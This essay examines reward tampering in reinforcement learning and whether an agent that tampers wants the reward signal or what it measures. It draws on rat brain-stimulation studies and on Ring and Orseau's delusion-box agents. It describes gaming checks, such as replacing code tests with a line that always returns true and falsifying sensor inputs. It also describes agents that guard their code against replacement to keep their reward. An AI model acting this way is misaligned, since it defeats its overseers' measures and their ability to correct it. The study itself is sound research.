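# Reward tampering as a test of whether agents desire the reward signal or what it measures

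## Reward, desire and where the agent ends

Reward tampering occurs when a learning system raises its own reward by interfering with whatever measures or delivers that reward, instead of doing the task the reward should track. For example, a robot that earns points for clean floors could hang a photograph of a clean floor in front of the camera that awards the points. Tampering can arise in reinforcement learning, a kind of machine learning in which a system learns from a numerical score of its own actions. Engineers worry about it because a system that tampers stops doing the job people built it for. It also looks like a test of motivation, because a robot that takes the points without cleaning the floor seems to have wanted the points all along. Whether that inference holds depends on what reward is, whether it belongs to the agent or the world, and what it takes to want something.

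### Learning from a number

Sutton and Barto (2018), in *Finite Markov Decision Processes*, a chapter of the field's standard textbook, call the learner and decision maker the agent, and everything it interacts with the environment. At each time step t the agent receives a representation of the environment's state, S_t, and picks an action, A_t. One step later the environment returns a number, the reward R_t+1, together with a new state. In a Markov decision process, the usual formal model, the probabilities of the next state and reward depend only on the present state and action. The rule by which the agent picks actions is its policy. Its objective is the return, which in the simplest case is the sum of all rewards up to a final step T:

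G_t = R_t+1 + R_t+2 + … + R_T

Designers use the reward to tell the agent what they want done. A maze runner might get −1 for every step before it escapes, and a can-collecting robot might get +1 for every can. Sutton and Barto say a chess program should get +1 for winning and nothing for taking pieces, because a program rewarded for captures might learn to capture pieces and lose the game.

This practice rests on a conjecture they call the reward hypothesis, which says that everything people mean by goals and purposes amounts to maximising the expected sum of a single received number. *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* (Abel, Ho and Harutyunyan, 2024) explains that the hypothesis holds only if the preferences behind the goal satisfy the four axioms of von Neumann and Morgenstern's utility theory and a fifth called temporal indifference. One of the axioms, completeness, requires a ranking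 of any two outcomes, so no such reward function captures the preferences of someone who finds a walk on the beach and a breakfast impossible to weigh against each other. In any case, the hypothesis concerns what a designer can write down as a reward, not what a system ends up wanting after training on that reward. The textbook's remark that the agent "always learns to maximize its reward" makes the two easy to confuse.

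Most useful actions earn nothing at the moment the agent takes them. Haas, in *Reinforcement learning*, a guide for philosophers of mind, gives the example of coffee: drinking it is rewarding and grinding the beans is not, yet grinding has a high expected value because it leads to drinking. Learning algorithms estimate such values from experience. One of them is Q-learning, which Butlin (2022), in *Machine Learning, Functions and Goals*, explains step by step. The agent keeps an estimate Q(s, a) of the total reward that will follow if it takes action a in state s. After each action it shifts the estimate in the direction of an error:

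R + γQ(s′, a′) − Q(s, a)

Here R is the reward just received, s′ the new state, a′ the best action available there, and γ a discount factor that shrinks later rewards. Suppose all estimates start at zero, γ is 0.9, and the agent corrects the whole error each time. The agent walks from one room to a second, which earns nothing, and then presses a lever that gives a reward of 10. The estimate for pressing the lever rises to 10. The next time the agent walks to the second room, that 10 enters the formula as the value of the best next action, and the estimate for walking rises to 9. In this way, earlier actions get credit for the reward they led to. A system called DQN combined the method with a neural network and reached human-level play on Atari video games, using pixels as its observations and the game score as its reward.

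Q-learning is model-free, meaning that the agent learns by trial which actions lead to reward, without predicting how they will change the world. A model-based agent uses a model of the world to plan, predicting where a course of action would lead before taking it. This difference matters a lot for tampering, because a planner could foresee a way of tampering that it has never tried, while a model-free learner can learn to tamper only by doing it by chance and getting the reward, or by generalising from something similar.

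The planner then needs a way to score the futures it predicts, and predicting the reward signal is only one option. In *Model-based RL, Desires, Brains, Wireheading*, Byrnes describes a planner that desires things in its model of the world, and a demon that keeps adjusting those desires to match the reward function. Together they form a reward-maximising system, but the planner alone pursues whatever it desires, which need not include reward.

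### The boundary and why it gives way

Sutton and Barto treat anything an agent cannot change at will as part of its environment. A robot's motors and sensors therefore belong to its environment, as do a person's muscles, skeleton and sense organs. They also place the computation of reward in the environment, even when it happens inside the body, because it defines the agent's task and so "must be beyond its ability to change arbitrarily". The boundary does not depend on what the agent knows. An agent may know exactly how its reward is produced and still face a hard problem, just as a person may know exactly how a Rubik's cube works and be unable to solve it.

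This convention causes no trouble for most engineered systems, because a person writes the reward function and the agent has no access to it. It fits animals less well. Juechems and Summerfield, in *Where does value come from?*, ask how a biological system could have an external reward function. An animal's rewards are sensory observations, such as the taste of an apple, and the animal has to work out their value for itself. The question is still open, and de Font-Reaulx (2026), in *Evidentialism about Reward*, asks what in us, if anything, the reward function corresponds to. Whatever the answer, an animal computes reward inside its own brain, where an electrode can reach the process.

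Artificial agents raise a problem when they can act on the machinery that computes their reward. If an agent could set its reward to any value at any time, the textbook rule would count the reward computation as part of the agent, and nothing outside the agent would define a task. More realistically, the agent has to drive somewhere, climb something or write some code before the reward changes. The reward computation then stays in the environment and the mathematics still applies, with tampering as one more way to get a high return. But the reward was placed outside the agent to define the task its designer had in mind, and it no longer does that.

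Everitt, Hutter and colleagues (2019), in *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning*, formally separate the observed reward, which the agent receives, from the intended reward, which would encourage the intended task. They write the reward in state S_t as R(S_t; Θ), where Θ stands for the settings of the reward function. In an ordinary Markov decision process, Θ never changes, so it can be omitted. Once the agent's actions can influence Θ, the agent may collect more observed reward by changing the settings than by doing the intended task. Everitt and colleagues treat this as one of the problems of embedded agency, which arise when an agent is part of the world it acts on. If Abel and colleagues are right that the field has detailed models of environments but no standard model of an agent, it is poorly equipped for these problems.

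### Signal, function and referent

For example, a cleaning robot might work in an office where a ceiling camera photographs the floor once a minute. A program uses each photograph to estimate what share of the floor is clean, and writes the estimate, a number between 0 and 1, to a file that the robot reads. The number is the reward signal, the program is the reward function, and the clean floor, which the number is supposed to measure, is the referent of the reward. The camera, program and file together make up the reward channel.

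The robot can tamper at several points along that channel. It can rewrite the program to always return 1, or overwrite the number in the file. Everitt and colleagues call both of these reward function tampering. They use the same term for influencing the labels, which the robot could do if the office manager sometimes retrains the program by labelling photographs "clean" or "dirty". They classify hanging a picture of a clean floor in front of the lens as input tampering, because the program works as before but receives false information. They also give the example of *Super Mario*, some versions of which contain a bug that lets a player run arbitrary code by making particular moves in the game. A capable agent might use it to set its own score.

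Exploiting a badly specified reward is different from tampering with it. Suppose the program gives one point for each patch of dirt that disappears. The robot could then repeatedly empty its dustbin onto the carpet and sweep up the same dirt. The camera, program and file would all be working properly, and the fault would lie with whoever chose to reward disappearing dirt. Everitt and colleagues exclude such gaming from reward tampering, while the wider terms "reward hacking" and "specification gaming" cover both. Byrnes's *Reward Function Design* includes an example of each. A boat in the video game *Coast Runners* gamed its reward by getting a high score in a way nobody wanted. A program that earns points when its code passes a set of tests could tamper with its reward by replacing the tests with a line that always returns "true".

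Some cases are hard to classify. A robot that pushes dirt under a rug leaves the equipment alone but still deprives the program of information about the floor. Everitt and colleagues' criterion for reward functions helps here if it is extended to inputs. An agent tampers if it breaks a condition that the designer assumed would hold. Whether hiding the dirt counts as tampering then depends on whether the designer was relying on dirt staying in view. So calling an act "tampering" describes its effect on the designer's assumptions and implies nothing about the agent's motive.

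Their term "instrumental goal" needs the same care, because it refers only to causes and rewards. In their sense, an agent has an instrumental goal to cause an event if it can cause the event and the event would increase its observed reward. They also call anything that optimises a reward signal an "RL agent", so their analysis concerns what such an optimiser stands to gain. A tampering test would have to find out whether a particular trained system is such an optimiser.

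Tampering suits that purpose better than gaming does. The robot that keeps sweeping up its own dirt might want points or might want dirt to disappear, and its behaviour fits both. When a robot overwrites the file, the number rises but the floor doesn't change, so wanting the number and caring about the floor would lead to different actions.

### Two accounts of what it is to want something

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Desire* (2009), the most widely held theory of desire ties it to action. In its crudest form, to desire P is to be disposed to act to bring P about. This is too broad, because a woman who tends to stutter would count as wanting to stutter. Philosophers therefore usually add a condition about belief, so that to desire P is to be disposed to take whatever actions one believes are likely to bring P about. Someone who wants a mango will go to the fridge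 if she believes there is one in it, and to the shop if she believes there isn't.

The added condition makes the dispositional account usable as a test. The cleaning robot's behaviour should change with its beliefs about what makes floors clean if it wants a clean floor, and with its beliefs about what raises the number if it wants a high number. An experimenter can change one set of beliefs without changing the other.

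Critics reply that a disposition to act is still not enough for desire. The philosopher Warren Quinn imagined a man, now known as Radioman, who turns on every radio he comes across. He gets no pleasure from it and can give no reason for it. The dispositional account implies that he wants the radios on, which seems wrong to many people. The account also has trouble explaining desires that no action could help satisfy, such as the wish never to have been born.

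Timothy Schroeder, later with Nomy Arpaly, proposed an alternative that starts from learning. On their account, as Pober (2024) states it in *The Revised Reward Theory of Desire*, to have an intrinsic desire that P (a desire for P at least partly for its own sake) is to constitute P as a reward. Something is a reward for a creature, in this technical sense, if it triggers a particular kind of learning. On this theory, the brain continually compares the reward it expected with the reward it is receiving and produces a learning signal from the difference. A positive signal strengthens whatever behaviour led to it.

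Arpaly and Schroeder illustrate this with Juan, an inexperienced dancer. He matches his partner's step, his partner smiles, and Juan's brain releases a positive learning signal. On their account, Juan wants the smile, probably as a sign of approval, which he wants for its own sake, but he does not want the learning signal. The signal helps make it true that he has a desire, because a desire on this theory is a lasting arrangement in which representations of something contribute to such signals. But the desire is for whatever is represented. For Juan to want the signal itself, representations of his own learning signals would have to drive his learning, and very few dancers represent their learning signals at all.

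The Stanford entry considers the theory the least initially plausible of the accounts it surveys, since the theory allows a creature to want sunny days without feeling anything about them or being inclined to do anything about them. Its defenders accept this. They argue that the brain's reward system is the common cause of the actions, feelings and thoughts people associate with desire, and that desire is whatever that common cause turns out to be. The *Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews* review of Schroeder's 2004 book, *Three Faces of Desire*, highlights his claim that the neural reward signal can diverge from pleasure. Pober notes that some researchers doubt whether the brain structures Schroeder identifies compute reward.

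Tan's *Can machines have desires?* extends the theory to artificial learners. Tan's example is a program that balances a pole on a moving cart. One part, the actor, chooses which way to push the cart. Another, the critic, predicts the reward, compares the prediction with the result and uses the difference to correct itself. Tan argues that the program can represent things as rewards and therefore can plausibly have desires.

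For the cleaning robot, the answer depends on where the agent ends. If the agent includes both the robot and the ceiling program, it represents the state of the floor and uses that representation to drive learning. By Schroeder's standard, it then constitutes a clean floor as a reward, or perhaps a clean-looking photograph, since it is hard to say how far along the causal chain a desire reaches. If the agent is the robot alone, as Sutton and Barto would have it, the reward reaches it only as a number, and it may have no representation of the floor that plays any part in producing that number. Under the reward-based account, the textbook convention about the agent's boundary can therefore determine what the system wants, or whether it wants anything.

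Pober's revision identifies desires with the states in which the reward system predicts that P will be rewarding, before P arrives. In a reinforcement learner, this places desire in the learned value estimates rather than the reward function, and the two can differ. The revision also matters for systems that have finished learning. If an engineer freezes a trained policy and removes the machinery that produced the learning signal, the original theory seems to imply that the system loses its desires, whereas on the dispositional account it would keep them.

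### What each hypothesis predicts

Suppose the robot now has a chance to tamper. It may want the signal, the referent, or neither. These hypotheses predict different behaviour only if the robot can tamper, knows it can, and can do so with little effort or risk. A robot that doesn't know about the camera will leave it alone whatever it wants. A robot that wants a high number will also leave the camera alone if it finds sweeping easier than climbing to the ceiling, or if it expects people to catch it and switch it off.

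The robot's first informed choice about tampering is better evidence of its earlier desires than its hundredth. The robot is a reinforcement learner and tampering produces reward, so once it has tampered a few dozen times, learning will have strengthened its disposition to tamper, whatever it wanted at the start.

| If the robot has… | Offered tampering that leaves the floor dirtier | Told that the number will stay at 1 for good |
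|---|---|---|
| a desire for the signal | tampers | stops cleaning |
| a desire for the referent (a clean floor) | declines | goes on cleaning |
| only habits | does what it did in similar situations in training | goes on as before |
| a desire for a third thing, such as a full dustbin | tampers, because there is more dirt to collect | goes on collecting dirt, and may spill some |
| no desires at all | no distinctive prediction | no distinctive prediction |

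The offer in the table includes a dirtier floor so that a robot that cares only about cleanliness has a reason to refuse. If tampering didn't affect the floor, that robot would have no reason either way, and might tamper by accident or out of curiosity. A robot that wants the signal should also resist repairs to the camera to protect its gains, while one that wants a clean floor might fix the camera itself, if a working camera helps it find dirt.

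Instrumental desires can make it harder to tell whether an agent wants the reward signal or what it measures. A robot that wants clean floors may overwrite the file because it expects a low score to get it scrapped, which would stop it from cleaning. It would then want the high score as a means to clean floors. A single desire can also be both instrumental and intrinsic. The Stanford entry describes a father who wants his child to be well for the child's sake and also because he would lose sleep worrying. To separate the two kinds of desire, an experimenter has to break the link between means and end, for example by convincing the robot that its score no longer affects whether it gets scrapped.

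Habit is the most ordinary of the "neither" explanations. Tan describes a man who leaves the refrigerator door open whenever he is hungry and in a hurry, even though he is annoyed when the milk goes bad. A robot could likewise sweep because training rewarded sweeping, and ignore the camera, without caring about the floor. A robot whose training happened to include tampering could also tamper from habit. We can recognize a habit by whether it persists when its consequences change. A robot that sweeps from habit keeps sweeping even after it has learned that its brushes now spread the dirt.

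A desire for something other than the signal or what it measures is harder to detect. Many learning systems plan using a learned estimate of value. *Reward Function Design* explains that training makes this estimate approximate the true reward, but that the approximation fails in unfamiliar situations. A robot whose dustbin always filled up as the floor got cleaner might have learned to value a full dustbin. In the first column of the table, it behaves just like a robot that wants the signal, so an observer who saw only that choice would wrongly conclude that it desires reward. The second column separates the two, because a robot that wants the signal has no reason to keep working once it is guaranteed a signal of 1.

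The last possibility is that the robot wants nothing. Butlin points out that something can have a function without having a goal. A heart has a function, and so does the image classifier AlexNet, which learned to label pictures by correcting its answers against the right ones, but neither pursues anything. Butlin thinks reinforcement learners differ because they come to select actions for what those actions make possible later. By that criterion, the cleaning robot is an agent with goals of some kind. *Desire homuncularism*, the abstract of a talk, adds a stricter requirement that complex desires about the world be built out of simpler ones. Systems such as DeepMind's Go-playing program AlphaGo, it says, seem to lack that structure and not to "really care". Someone who holds this view can accept every observation in a tampering test and still deny that the robot wants anything. For a dispositional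 theorist, the robot desires a clean floor if its behaviour follows its beliefs about the floor through enough changes of circumstance, because such behaviour is all that the desire consists in.

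## Electrical stimulation of the brain's reward system

Since the 1950s, animals and people have pressed levers and buttons to electrically stimulate the reward systems in their own brains. The word "wireheading" comes from these experiments. The referent of an animal's reward is whatever its reward system evolved to respond to, such as food, and an electrode lets the animal raise the reward signal without obtaining that referent.

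### The rat and the lever

The psychologist James Olds discovered the effect by accident at McGill University. Thompson (1999) quotes his account in *James Olds*. Olds had aimed an electrode at a part of a rat's midbrain that controls sleep, but it landed in another nerve pathway. Whenever the rat entered one corner of a box, he gave its brain a mild shock, and the rat kept going back to that corner. Soon he could lead the rat almost anywhere by giving it a shock for each step in the right direction. He then withheld food for 24 hours, put the rat on a T-shaped platform with mash in both arms, and gave it a shock halfway along the right arm. The rat learned to go to that point and stopped there every time without going on to the food.

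Olds and Milner (1954), in *Positive reinforcement produced by electrical stimulation of septal area and other regions*, let rats switch on the current themselves by pressing a lever. As NeuWrite West's *Olds & Milner, 1954* describes the method, the lever worked for three hours and then did nothing for 30 minutes, and the experimenters counted the 30-second intervals in which the rat pressed at least once. The study used 15 rats with electrodes in different regions. SimpleStudy's *Olds & Milner (1954) Positive Reinforcement Produced by Electrical Stimulation* lists the results by site, including these:

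| Electrode site | Rats | Time spent responding, current on | Time spent responding, current off |
|---|---|---|---|
| Septal area | 4 | 75–92% | 6–21% |
| Mammillothalamic tract | 1 | 71% | 9% |
| Cingulate | 2 | 36–37% | 9–10% |
| Hippocampus | 1 | 11% | 14% |
| Medial geniculate | 2 | 0% | 21–31% |

Stimulating the septal area, near the middle of the brain, had the strongest effect. Rats with electrodes in the medial geniculate pressed the lever only when it did nothing, so they probably found the current unpleasant. Most sites were tested in only one or two rats, but a larger survey found the same mixture of effects. *Self-Stimulation of the Brain* (Olds, 1958) reports that of 76 electrodes placed roughly at random, 36 led rats to seek stimulation, 11 led them to avoid it, and the rest had no effect on motivation.

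Rats that received no current pressed the pedal about 25 times in their first hour, because they had to step on it to look out of the box, and at most five times an hour after that. Rats that received current pressed at least 200 times an hour, and up to 7,000 with electrodes at the best sites. Some rats with electrodes in the hypothalamus kept pressing as long as they physically could. One pressed more than 2,000 times an hour for 26 hours, slept, and started again. Rats with electrodes further forward in the brain seemed to become satiated. One that pressed 1,000 times in a one-hour session pressed only 1,000 times in total when it had the pedal for 24 hours.

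Olds considered whether the small box might be making the rats press compulsively, without really seeking the current. He therefore made hungry rats run a maze to reach the pedal. Their average time on the first run of the day fell from over 100 seconds on the first day to 12 on the fourth, even though they had not yet received any current that day. In another test, rats had to cross a grid that shocked their feet. Well-fed rats running for brain stimulation tolerated far more pain than rats running for food after a day without eating. *The Convergence Model of Brain Reward Circuitry* repeats an unpublished story about macaques that would not let go of the device until a mechanic pulled it away with a motor made for retracting an aircraft's landing gear.

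### What people said they felt

Unlike rats, a few psychiatric and neurological patients could describe what the stimulation felt like, though the evidence from them is poor. HedWeb's *Toward a Psychocivilized Society*, an excerpt from a book by the brain-stimulation researcher José Delgado, describes a man with narcolepsy who carried a stimulator for 17 weeks. The button he pressed most stimulated his septal region. He said it made him feel "good", as if he were building up to an orgasm, but he could not reach one and often felt impatient and anxious.

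The best-known patient is B-19, a 24-year-old man whom the psychiatrist Robert Heath treated at Tulane University in an attempt to make him heterosexual. Scientific American's *Bizarre Brain-Implant Experiment Sought to “Cure” Homosexuality* notes that he was in police custody when he agreed to take part. He stimulated his septal region 1,200 times in one three-hour session and 1,500 times in another, and protested whenever the staff took the device away. He reported pleasure, alertness, warmth and sexual arousal. The neuropsychologist Elliot Valenstein accused Heath of working without controls and interpreting the data to fit what he wanted to find, so B-19's reports are weak evidence of what he felt. His protests show that he wanted to continue, at least at that moment, but they don't show that pleasure was the reason.

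Heath's report on two earlier patients, *Electrical Self-Stimulation of the Brain in Man*, had already concluded that people will stimulate some regions at high frequency for reasons other than pleasure. According to *Bilateral cortical representation of orgasmic ecstasy localized by depth electrodes*, researchers still disagree about whether stimulating the septal region gives pleasure or only produces a craving for more stimulation.

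### "Wanting" and "liking"

The neuroscientist Kent Berridge's terms "liking" and "wanting" can describe that second possibility. "Liking" is the pleasure reaction to a reward, and "wanting", which he also calls incentive salience, is a pull toward rewards and the cues that predict them. He keeps the quotation marks because either reaction can occur without conscious feeling. "Wanting" also differs from ordinary wanting, which Berridge (2018), in *Evolving Concepts of Emotion and Motivation*, calls a cognitive form of desire. Usually all three occur together, as when someone wants a coffee, feels drawn to the smell and enjoys the taste.

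In the 1980s most researchers thought that dopamine, a chemical messenger central to the reward system, produced pleasure. *The Incentive-Sensitization Theory of Addiction 30 Years On* (Robinson and Berridge, 2024) describes experiments with rats that changed this view. Rats lick their lips at sweet tastes and gape at bitter ones, much as human infants do, so researchers can measure "liking" from their faces without making them work for a reward. The experimenters destroyed 98–99% of the dopamine in the relevant parts of some rats' brains. These rats never voluntarily ate, drank or pursued any other reward, but they still licked their lips normally when sugar solution entered their mouths. Stimulating the dopamine system made rats pursue and eat more food, but they showed no more signs of "liking" it.

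Studies in people support the same conclusion. Drugs that suppress dopamine reduce how much people say they want a reward but not how much they say they like it. In one study, cocaine users could press one button for saline or another for a dose of cocaine too small to feel. They said that both buttons were worthless and that they were pressing them equally often, but they pressed the cocaine button more.

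Edmund Rolls, another neuroscientist, argues in *Emotion, Motivation, Reasoning, and How Their Brain Systems Are Related* that such splits are exceptional. He thinks wanting normally follows the value of the reward, and that the two separate mostly when something artificially interferes with dopamine. If he is right, the split may explain little about why people drink coffee. But his objection doesn't support the theory that rats self-stimulate for pleasure, because an electrode is an artificial interference. A rat that presses 2,000 times an hour may be enjoying itself, but the pressing alone is not good evidence that it is.

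### What the rat could want

The rat probably does not want the lever for its own sake, because the first rat to use such a lever pressed it about every five seconds until the experimenter cut the current, then pressed about seven more times and went to sleep. It also cannot want the current itself, since a rat has no concept of electricity or of the wire in its skull. At most, it wants something the current causes.

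What the rat is after may differ from one electrode to another. Olds found that hunger made rats press faster at some sites, and male hormones made them press faster at others. One castrated rat worked for a weak current when its testosterone was high and ignored a much stronger one when it was low. Rolls, Burton and Mora found in *Neurophysiological analysis of brain stimulation reward* (1980) that stimulation at some sites activates neurons that respond to the sight or taste of food in a hungry animal. Stimulating these sites may be like putting the photograph in front of the cleaning robot's camera, and the rat may be after something like the taste of food. At other sites the current may act further along the channel, which is more like overwriting the number in the robot's file.

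It is also possible that the rat represents no outcome. "Wanting" can attach to a cue, so the pedal itself may have come to attract the rat without the rat expecting anything from it. The cocaine users make this easier to believe, because they reported expecting nothing from the buttons. The maze runs count somewhat against it, since the rats headed for a pedal they could not yet see, but each turn in the maze might have become attractive too. An experimenter could test the idea by making the stimulation unpleasant somewhere away from the pedal and then putting the rat back in the box. A rat that expects the stimulation should hesitate before its first press, while a rat attracted only by the pedal should press as before.

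### Satisfying, creating or bypassing a desire

On the reward-based account, to desire something is to constitute it as a reward, so what the rat desires depends on what its brain represents when it produces a learning signal. On the first shock, the brain need not represent anything the rat desires, because the current can trigger learning directly. In that case, the shock bypasses the rat's desires without satisfying any of them. At a site where the current mimics the taste of food, it engages the rat's desire for food but doesn't satisfy it, because the rat has eaten nothing.

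The two versions of the theory differ on whether the rat has a new desire after many shocks. As Pober explains, Arpaly and Schroeder hold that addiction distorts the reward a brain expects, so that an addict's brain keeps predicting more reward than the drug delivers. Since they tie desires to the reward received, they conclude that addictive behaviour does not come from the addict's intrinsic desires. Pober ties desires to the predictions, so he counts an inflated prediction as a desire. By his standard, a rat whose brain has learned to predict reward from pressing has acquired a desire to press, whereas on the original theory it may only have a mistaken prediction.

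How far the rat's forecast goes wrong depends on whether the current acts as a reward or as a prediction error. If it acts as a reward of 10, the forecast for pressing rises to 10, the prediction error disappears and learning stops. If it instead produces a prediction error of, say, +1 at every press, whatever the rat expected, the forecast keeps rising without levelling off. Pressing rates can't easily distinguish these cases, because there is a limit to how fast a rat can press.

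### Hearing about the electrode and trying it

Many people have read about B-19 without wanting an electrode themselves. Surgery is one deterrent, but Steven Byrnes's *Model-based RL, Desires, Brains, Wireheading* suggests another that would remain even if the procedure were safe and painless. His planner starts with no desires and gets them from a learning process called the demon. The demon compares how much the planner desires what is happening with the reward that arrives, and edits the desires to reduce any mismatch. If the planner desires an event at 10 points and the reward is −5, the demon makes the event less desirable. The demon understands nothing about the world, so it relies on crude rules, such as crediting whatever the planner is thinking about when an unexpected reward arrives.

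Suppose a woman who loves her children and her work reads that pressing a button would give her more reward than anything else in her life. Reading this changes her beliefs but not her desires, because she has not received the reward. She imagines a future spent pressing the button and judges it by her current desires. She declines because she would neglect her children and leave her work unfinished.

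Byrnes adds a principle he calls "finders keepers". A child learns that eating candy brings reward and comes to desire candy. Years later she learns that certain signals occur in her brain whenever she eats it. These signals predict the reward just as well, but her desire for candy already predicts it, so no mismatch remains to make her desire the signals.

If the woman presses the button, she gets a large reward that nothing in her mind predicted. The process credits whatever she is attending to, perhaps the button or the warm feeling, and after a few presses she may crave it. She may still not desire the reward signal, because Byrnes notes that credit may go mainly to things that slightly precede the surprise, which would favour the button over the signal. He therefore expects most learners to develop a weak wireheading drive, in which they desire more reward alongside other things, rather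 than a strong one, in which they care only about reward.

This informal model doesn't imply that everyone who has only heard of the electrode will refuse it. Someone who has already learned to desire pleasant feelings in general might ask for one after reading a description. But the model does explain how a refusal and a craving can both be sincere. It also limits what we can infer from the rats, because their early presses may have created the desire that drives the later ones.

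### What carries over to machines

Neuroscience gives some support for comparing the rats with artificial learners. In *The Evaluative Mind*, Haas (2023) reviews evidence that the firing of dopamine neurons closely matches the prediction errors of temporal-difference learning, the family of methods that includes Q-learning. The rats therefore give some reason to expect that if a machine stumbles on a way to raise its reward signal and keeps learning from the result, it will use that method more often. Byrnes's distinction between knowing about a reward and having received it should also apply to any machine built like his planner, and it fits the AI researcher Alex Turner's claim that trained policies need not aim at reward.

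The rat experiments provide much less evidence about whether a machine would choose to tamper before it had tried. Olds put the electrode in the rat's brain and the pedal in its path, and the rat first pressed the pedal by accident. Unlike the robot in an informed tampering test, the rat never chose between its reward and what the reward was for while understanding the difference.

A dopamine signal adjusts later behaviour, but it also seems to produce "wanting" immediately, which may be why a resting rat started pressing again after a single shock it had not pressed for. In a standard artificial learner, the reward changes the policy only through training. Once training stops, a higher number in the reward file has no effect on what the policy does unless the policy observes it.

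Haas notes that animals may get their reward from evolved mechanisms that turn sensations into pleasure or displeasure. Those mechanisms depend on the state of the body. The rat sought more or less stimulation depending on its hunger and hormones, and even the most persistent rat eventually slept. A program has no such drives unless its designer or its training supplies them, and it may have nothing that corresponds to "liking", in which case it could not be seeking reward for pleasure.

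## An agent that can falsify its own observations

Olds's rats learned what the pedal did by pressing it. Theorists can also study an agent that knows what such a pedal would do before pressing it, and whose objective they have specified exactly. Ring and Orseau (2011), in *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents*, gave an ideal planner a device that let it rewrite its own observations, and asked which objectives would lead it to use the device.

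### An ideal planner

Their agents are variations on AIXI, Marcus Hutter's mathematical model of a perfect reinforcement learner. AIXI assumes that its environment is a computer program that takes the agent's actions as input and outputs its observations, including the reward. It doesn't know which program, so it starts with all of them and gives each program n bits long a weight of 2^−n, which means that each extra bit halves the weight. After each observation, AIXI discards every program that would have output something different. It uses the remaining programs to predict the results of each possible action, and picks the one with the highest expected total reward.

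In symbols, if h is the history of actions and observations so far, the value of taking action a next is

v(ha) = Σ_o ρ(o | ha) · v(hao)

Here ρ(o | ha) is the probability the agent gives to observing o, and v(hao) is the value of the longer history that would result. The value of a history is the utility of its latest step plus the value of the best action available after it:

v(h) = w · u(h) + max_a v(ha)

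The weight w sets how much the agent cares about that point in the future. For AIXI, the utility u(h) is the latest reward, a number between 0 and 1. No computer could run AIXI, because it would have to consider infinitely many programs. Ring and Orseau accept this because they are interested in the theoretical limits of what real agents could do. The formulas also separate the agent's intelligence from its objective, so replacing u produces an equally capable planner that pursues something else.

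### The delusion box

Every observation the agent receives from the world first passes through what Ring and Orseau call the delusion box. Each of the agent's actions combines an ordinary action in the world with a program for the box to run. The box initially passes observations on unchanged, but the agent can program it to output anything. Nobody outside can read the program, so inspecting the box won't expose the agent. Ring and Orseau also assume that the agent has explored enough to be as sure as it needs to be that the box exists. They gave the box to four agents.

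| Agent | What gives it utility | Does it use the box? |
|---|---|---|
| Reward-maximising | a high reward | yes |
| Goal-seeking | observations that fit a set description, the sooner the better | yes |
| Prediction-seeking | predicting its next observation correctly | yes |
| Knowledge-seeking | observations that rule out as many possible environments as it can | not consistently |

The reward-maximising agent compares the average reward it expects from using the box and from leaving it alone. Let P be the agent's probability that the box exists, and r̄ the average reward it expects if it has a box and doesn't use it. Programming the box to output a reward of 1 is worth at least P per step. Leaving it alone is worth at most P · r̄ + (1 − P), which generously assumes full reward in a world without a box. The agent therefore does better using the box once P exceeds 1/(2 − r̄). If it expects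 an average reward of 0.5 without using the box, it will use the box by the time it is two-thirds sure that the box exists. If it expects 0.9, it may wait until it is 91% sure. The short reference entry *Delusion Box* notes that the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky had already argued that AIXI would find ways to control its reward channel.

The goal-seeking agent gets utility only once, when its observations fit the description of the goal, and that utility halves with every step of delay. Suppose three falsified observations would fit the description "the floor is clean" and real cleaning would take ten steps. Using the box then has an expected utility of at least P · 2^−3, and cleaning has at most 2^−10, so the agent will use the box once P exceeds 2^−7, or about 0.8%. This happens because the designer wrote the goal as a condition on observations, so falsified observations of a clean floor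 count as much as genuine ones. Replacing the reward with a goal therefore does not prevent tampering by itself.

The prediction-seeking agent can program the box to show the same thing forever and then predict it perfectly. The more initial weight a hypothesis has, the fewer wrong predictions the agent makes before settling on it, and all the environments that contain a box together have more weight than the true environment alone. The agent therefore becomes convinced that it has a box before it has worked out the rest of the world, and then uses the box to replace its real observations.

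The knowledge-seeking agent tries to rule out possible environments. If it controls the box's output, it will see the same output in every environment that has a box, so it cannot rule out any of them. To learn more, it has to observe the environment directly. Ring and Orseau argue this for a version of the agent that already knows the true environment, and expect the learning version to behave similarly. They argue for all four results but don't claim to have proved them.

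So far, using the box has posed no risk to the agents. Ring and Orseau next put the agent's own code in the environment, where something could change it. In their simplest case, the only possible change replaces the agent with a "simpleton" that always takes the same action and sets the box to output zero. The reward-maximising agent then gets a reward of 1 exactly when its code is intact, so it behaves like an agent built only to survive. Olds's most persistent rats pressed until they could not continue, but this agent would interrupt its use of the box to deal with any threat to its future reward. The prediction-seeking agent has a harder choice because it must look at the world to stay safe, and looking causes prediction errors.

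### The gridworld demonstration

Aslanides (2016), in *AIXIJS*, built simplified versions of AIXI and its relatives that run in a web browser. *Universal Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (Aslanides, Leike and Hutter, 2017) notes that theorists had until then proved many results about these agents, but nobody had studied their behaviour experimentally. The simplified AIXI considers a limited set of possible environments and plans six moves ahead. It moves around a grid, looking for a tile that dispenses reward. Another tile alters the agent's sensors so that every later observation carries a reward of about 10^16, the largest whole number the programming language handles safely.

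At first the agent searches for the dispenser. Once the other tile is within six moves, the agent goes straight there instead. After that, every action brings the same enormous reward, so the agent has no reason to prefer one to another and does nothing useful.

The agent heads for a tile it has never stepped on, so its model must already include what the tile does. The timing of a tampering test matters, because an observer who watched only while the tile was seven or more moves away would have seen no interest in tampering. But the demonstration provides little independent evidence that reinforcement learners tamper, because Aslanides designed it to illustrate the theory and describes tampering as "almost by definition" the rational choice for an agent that wants to maximise reward.

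In another of the thesis's experiments, two knowledge-seeking agents that sought unpredictable observations found a source of random noise and stopped exploring. A third, which sought observations that changed its beliefs, explored normally. Ring and Orseau's knowledge-seeking agent never faced this problem because their environments were deterministic programs.

### What using the box reveals

Three of the four agents use the box, but only one of them wants reward. If we saw an agent falsify its observations, we could conclude that its objective depended on its inputs, but not that it wanted the reward signal. The way it used the box would be more informative, because the reward-maximising agent needs to change only the reward, while the prediction-seeking agent has to replace everything it sees and could meet its objective with a constant reward of zero.

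A refusal to tamper is just as ambiguous. A cleaning robot built to seek knowledge would leave its camera alone without caring about clean floors, and might prefer dirty ones if they gave it more to learn.

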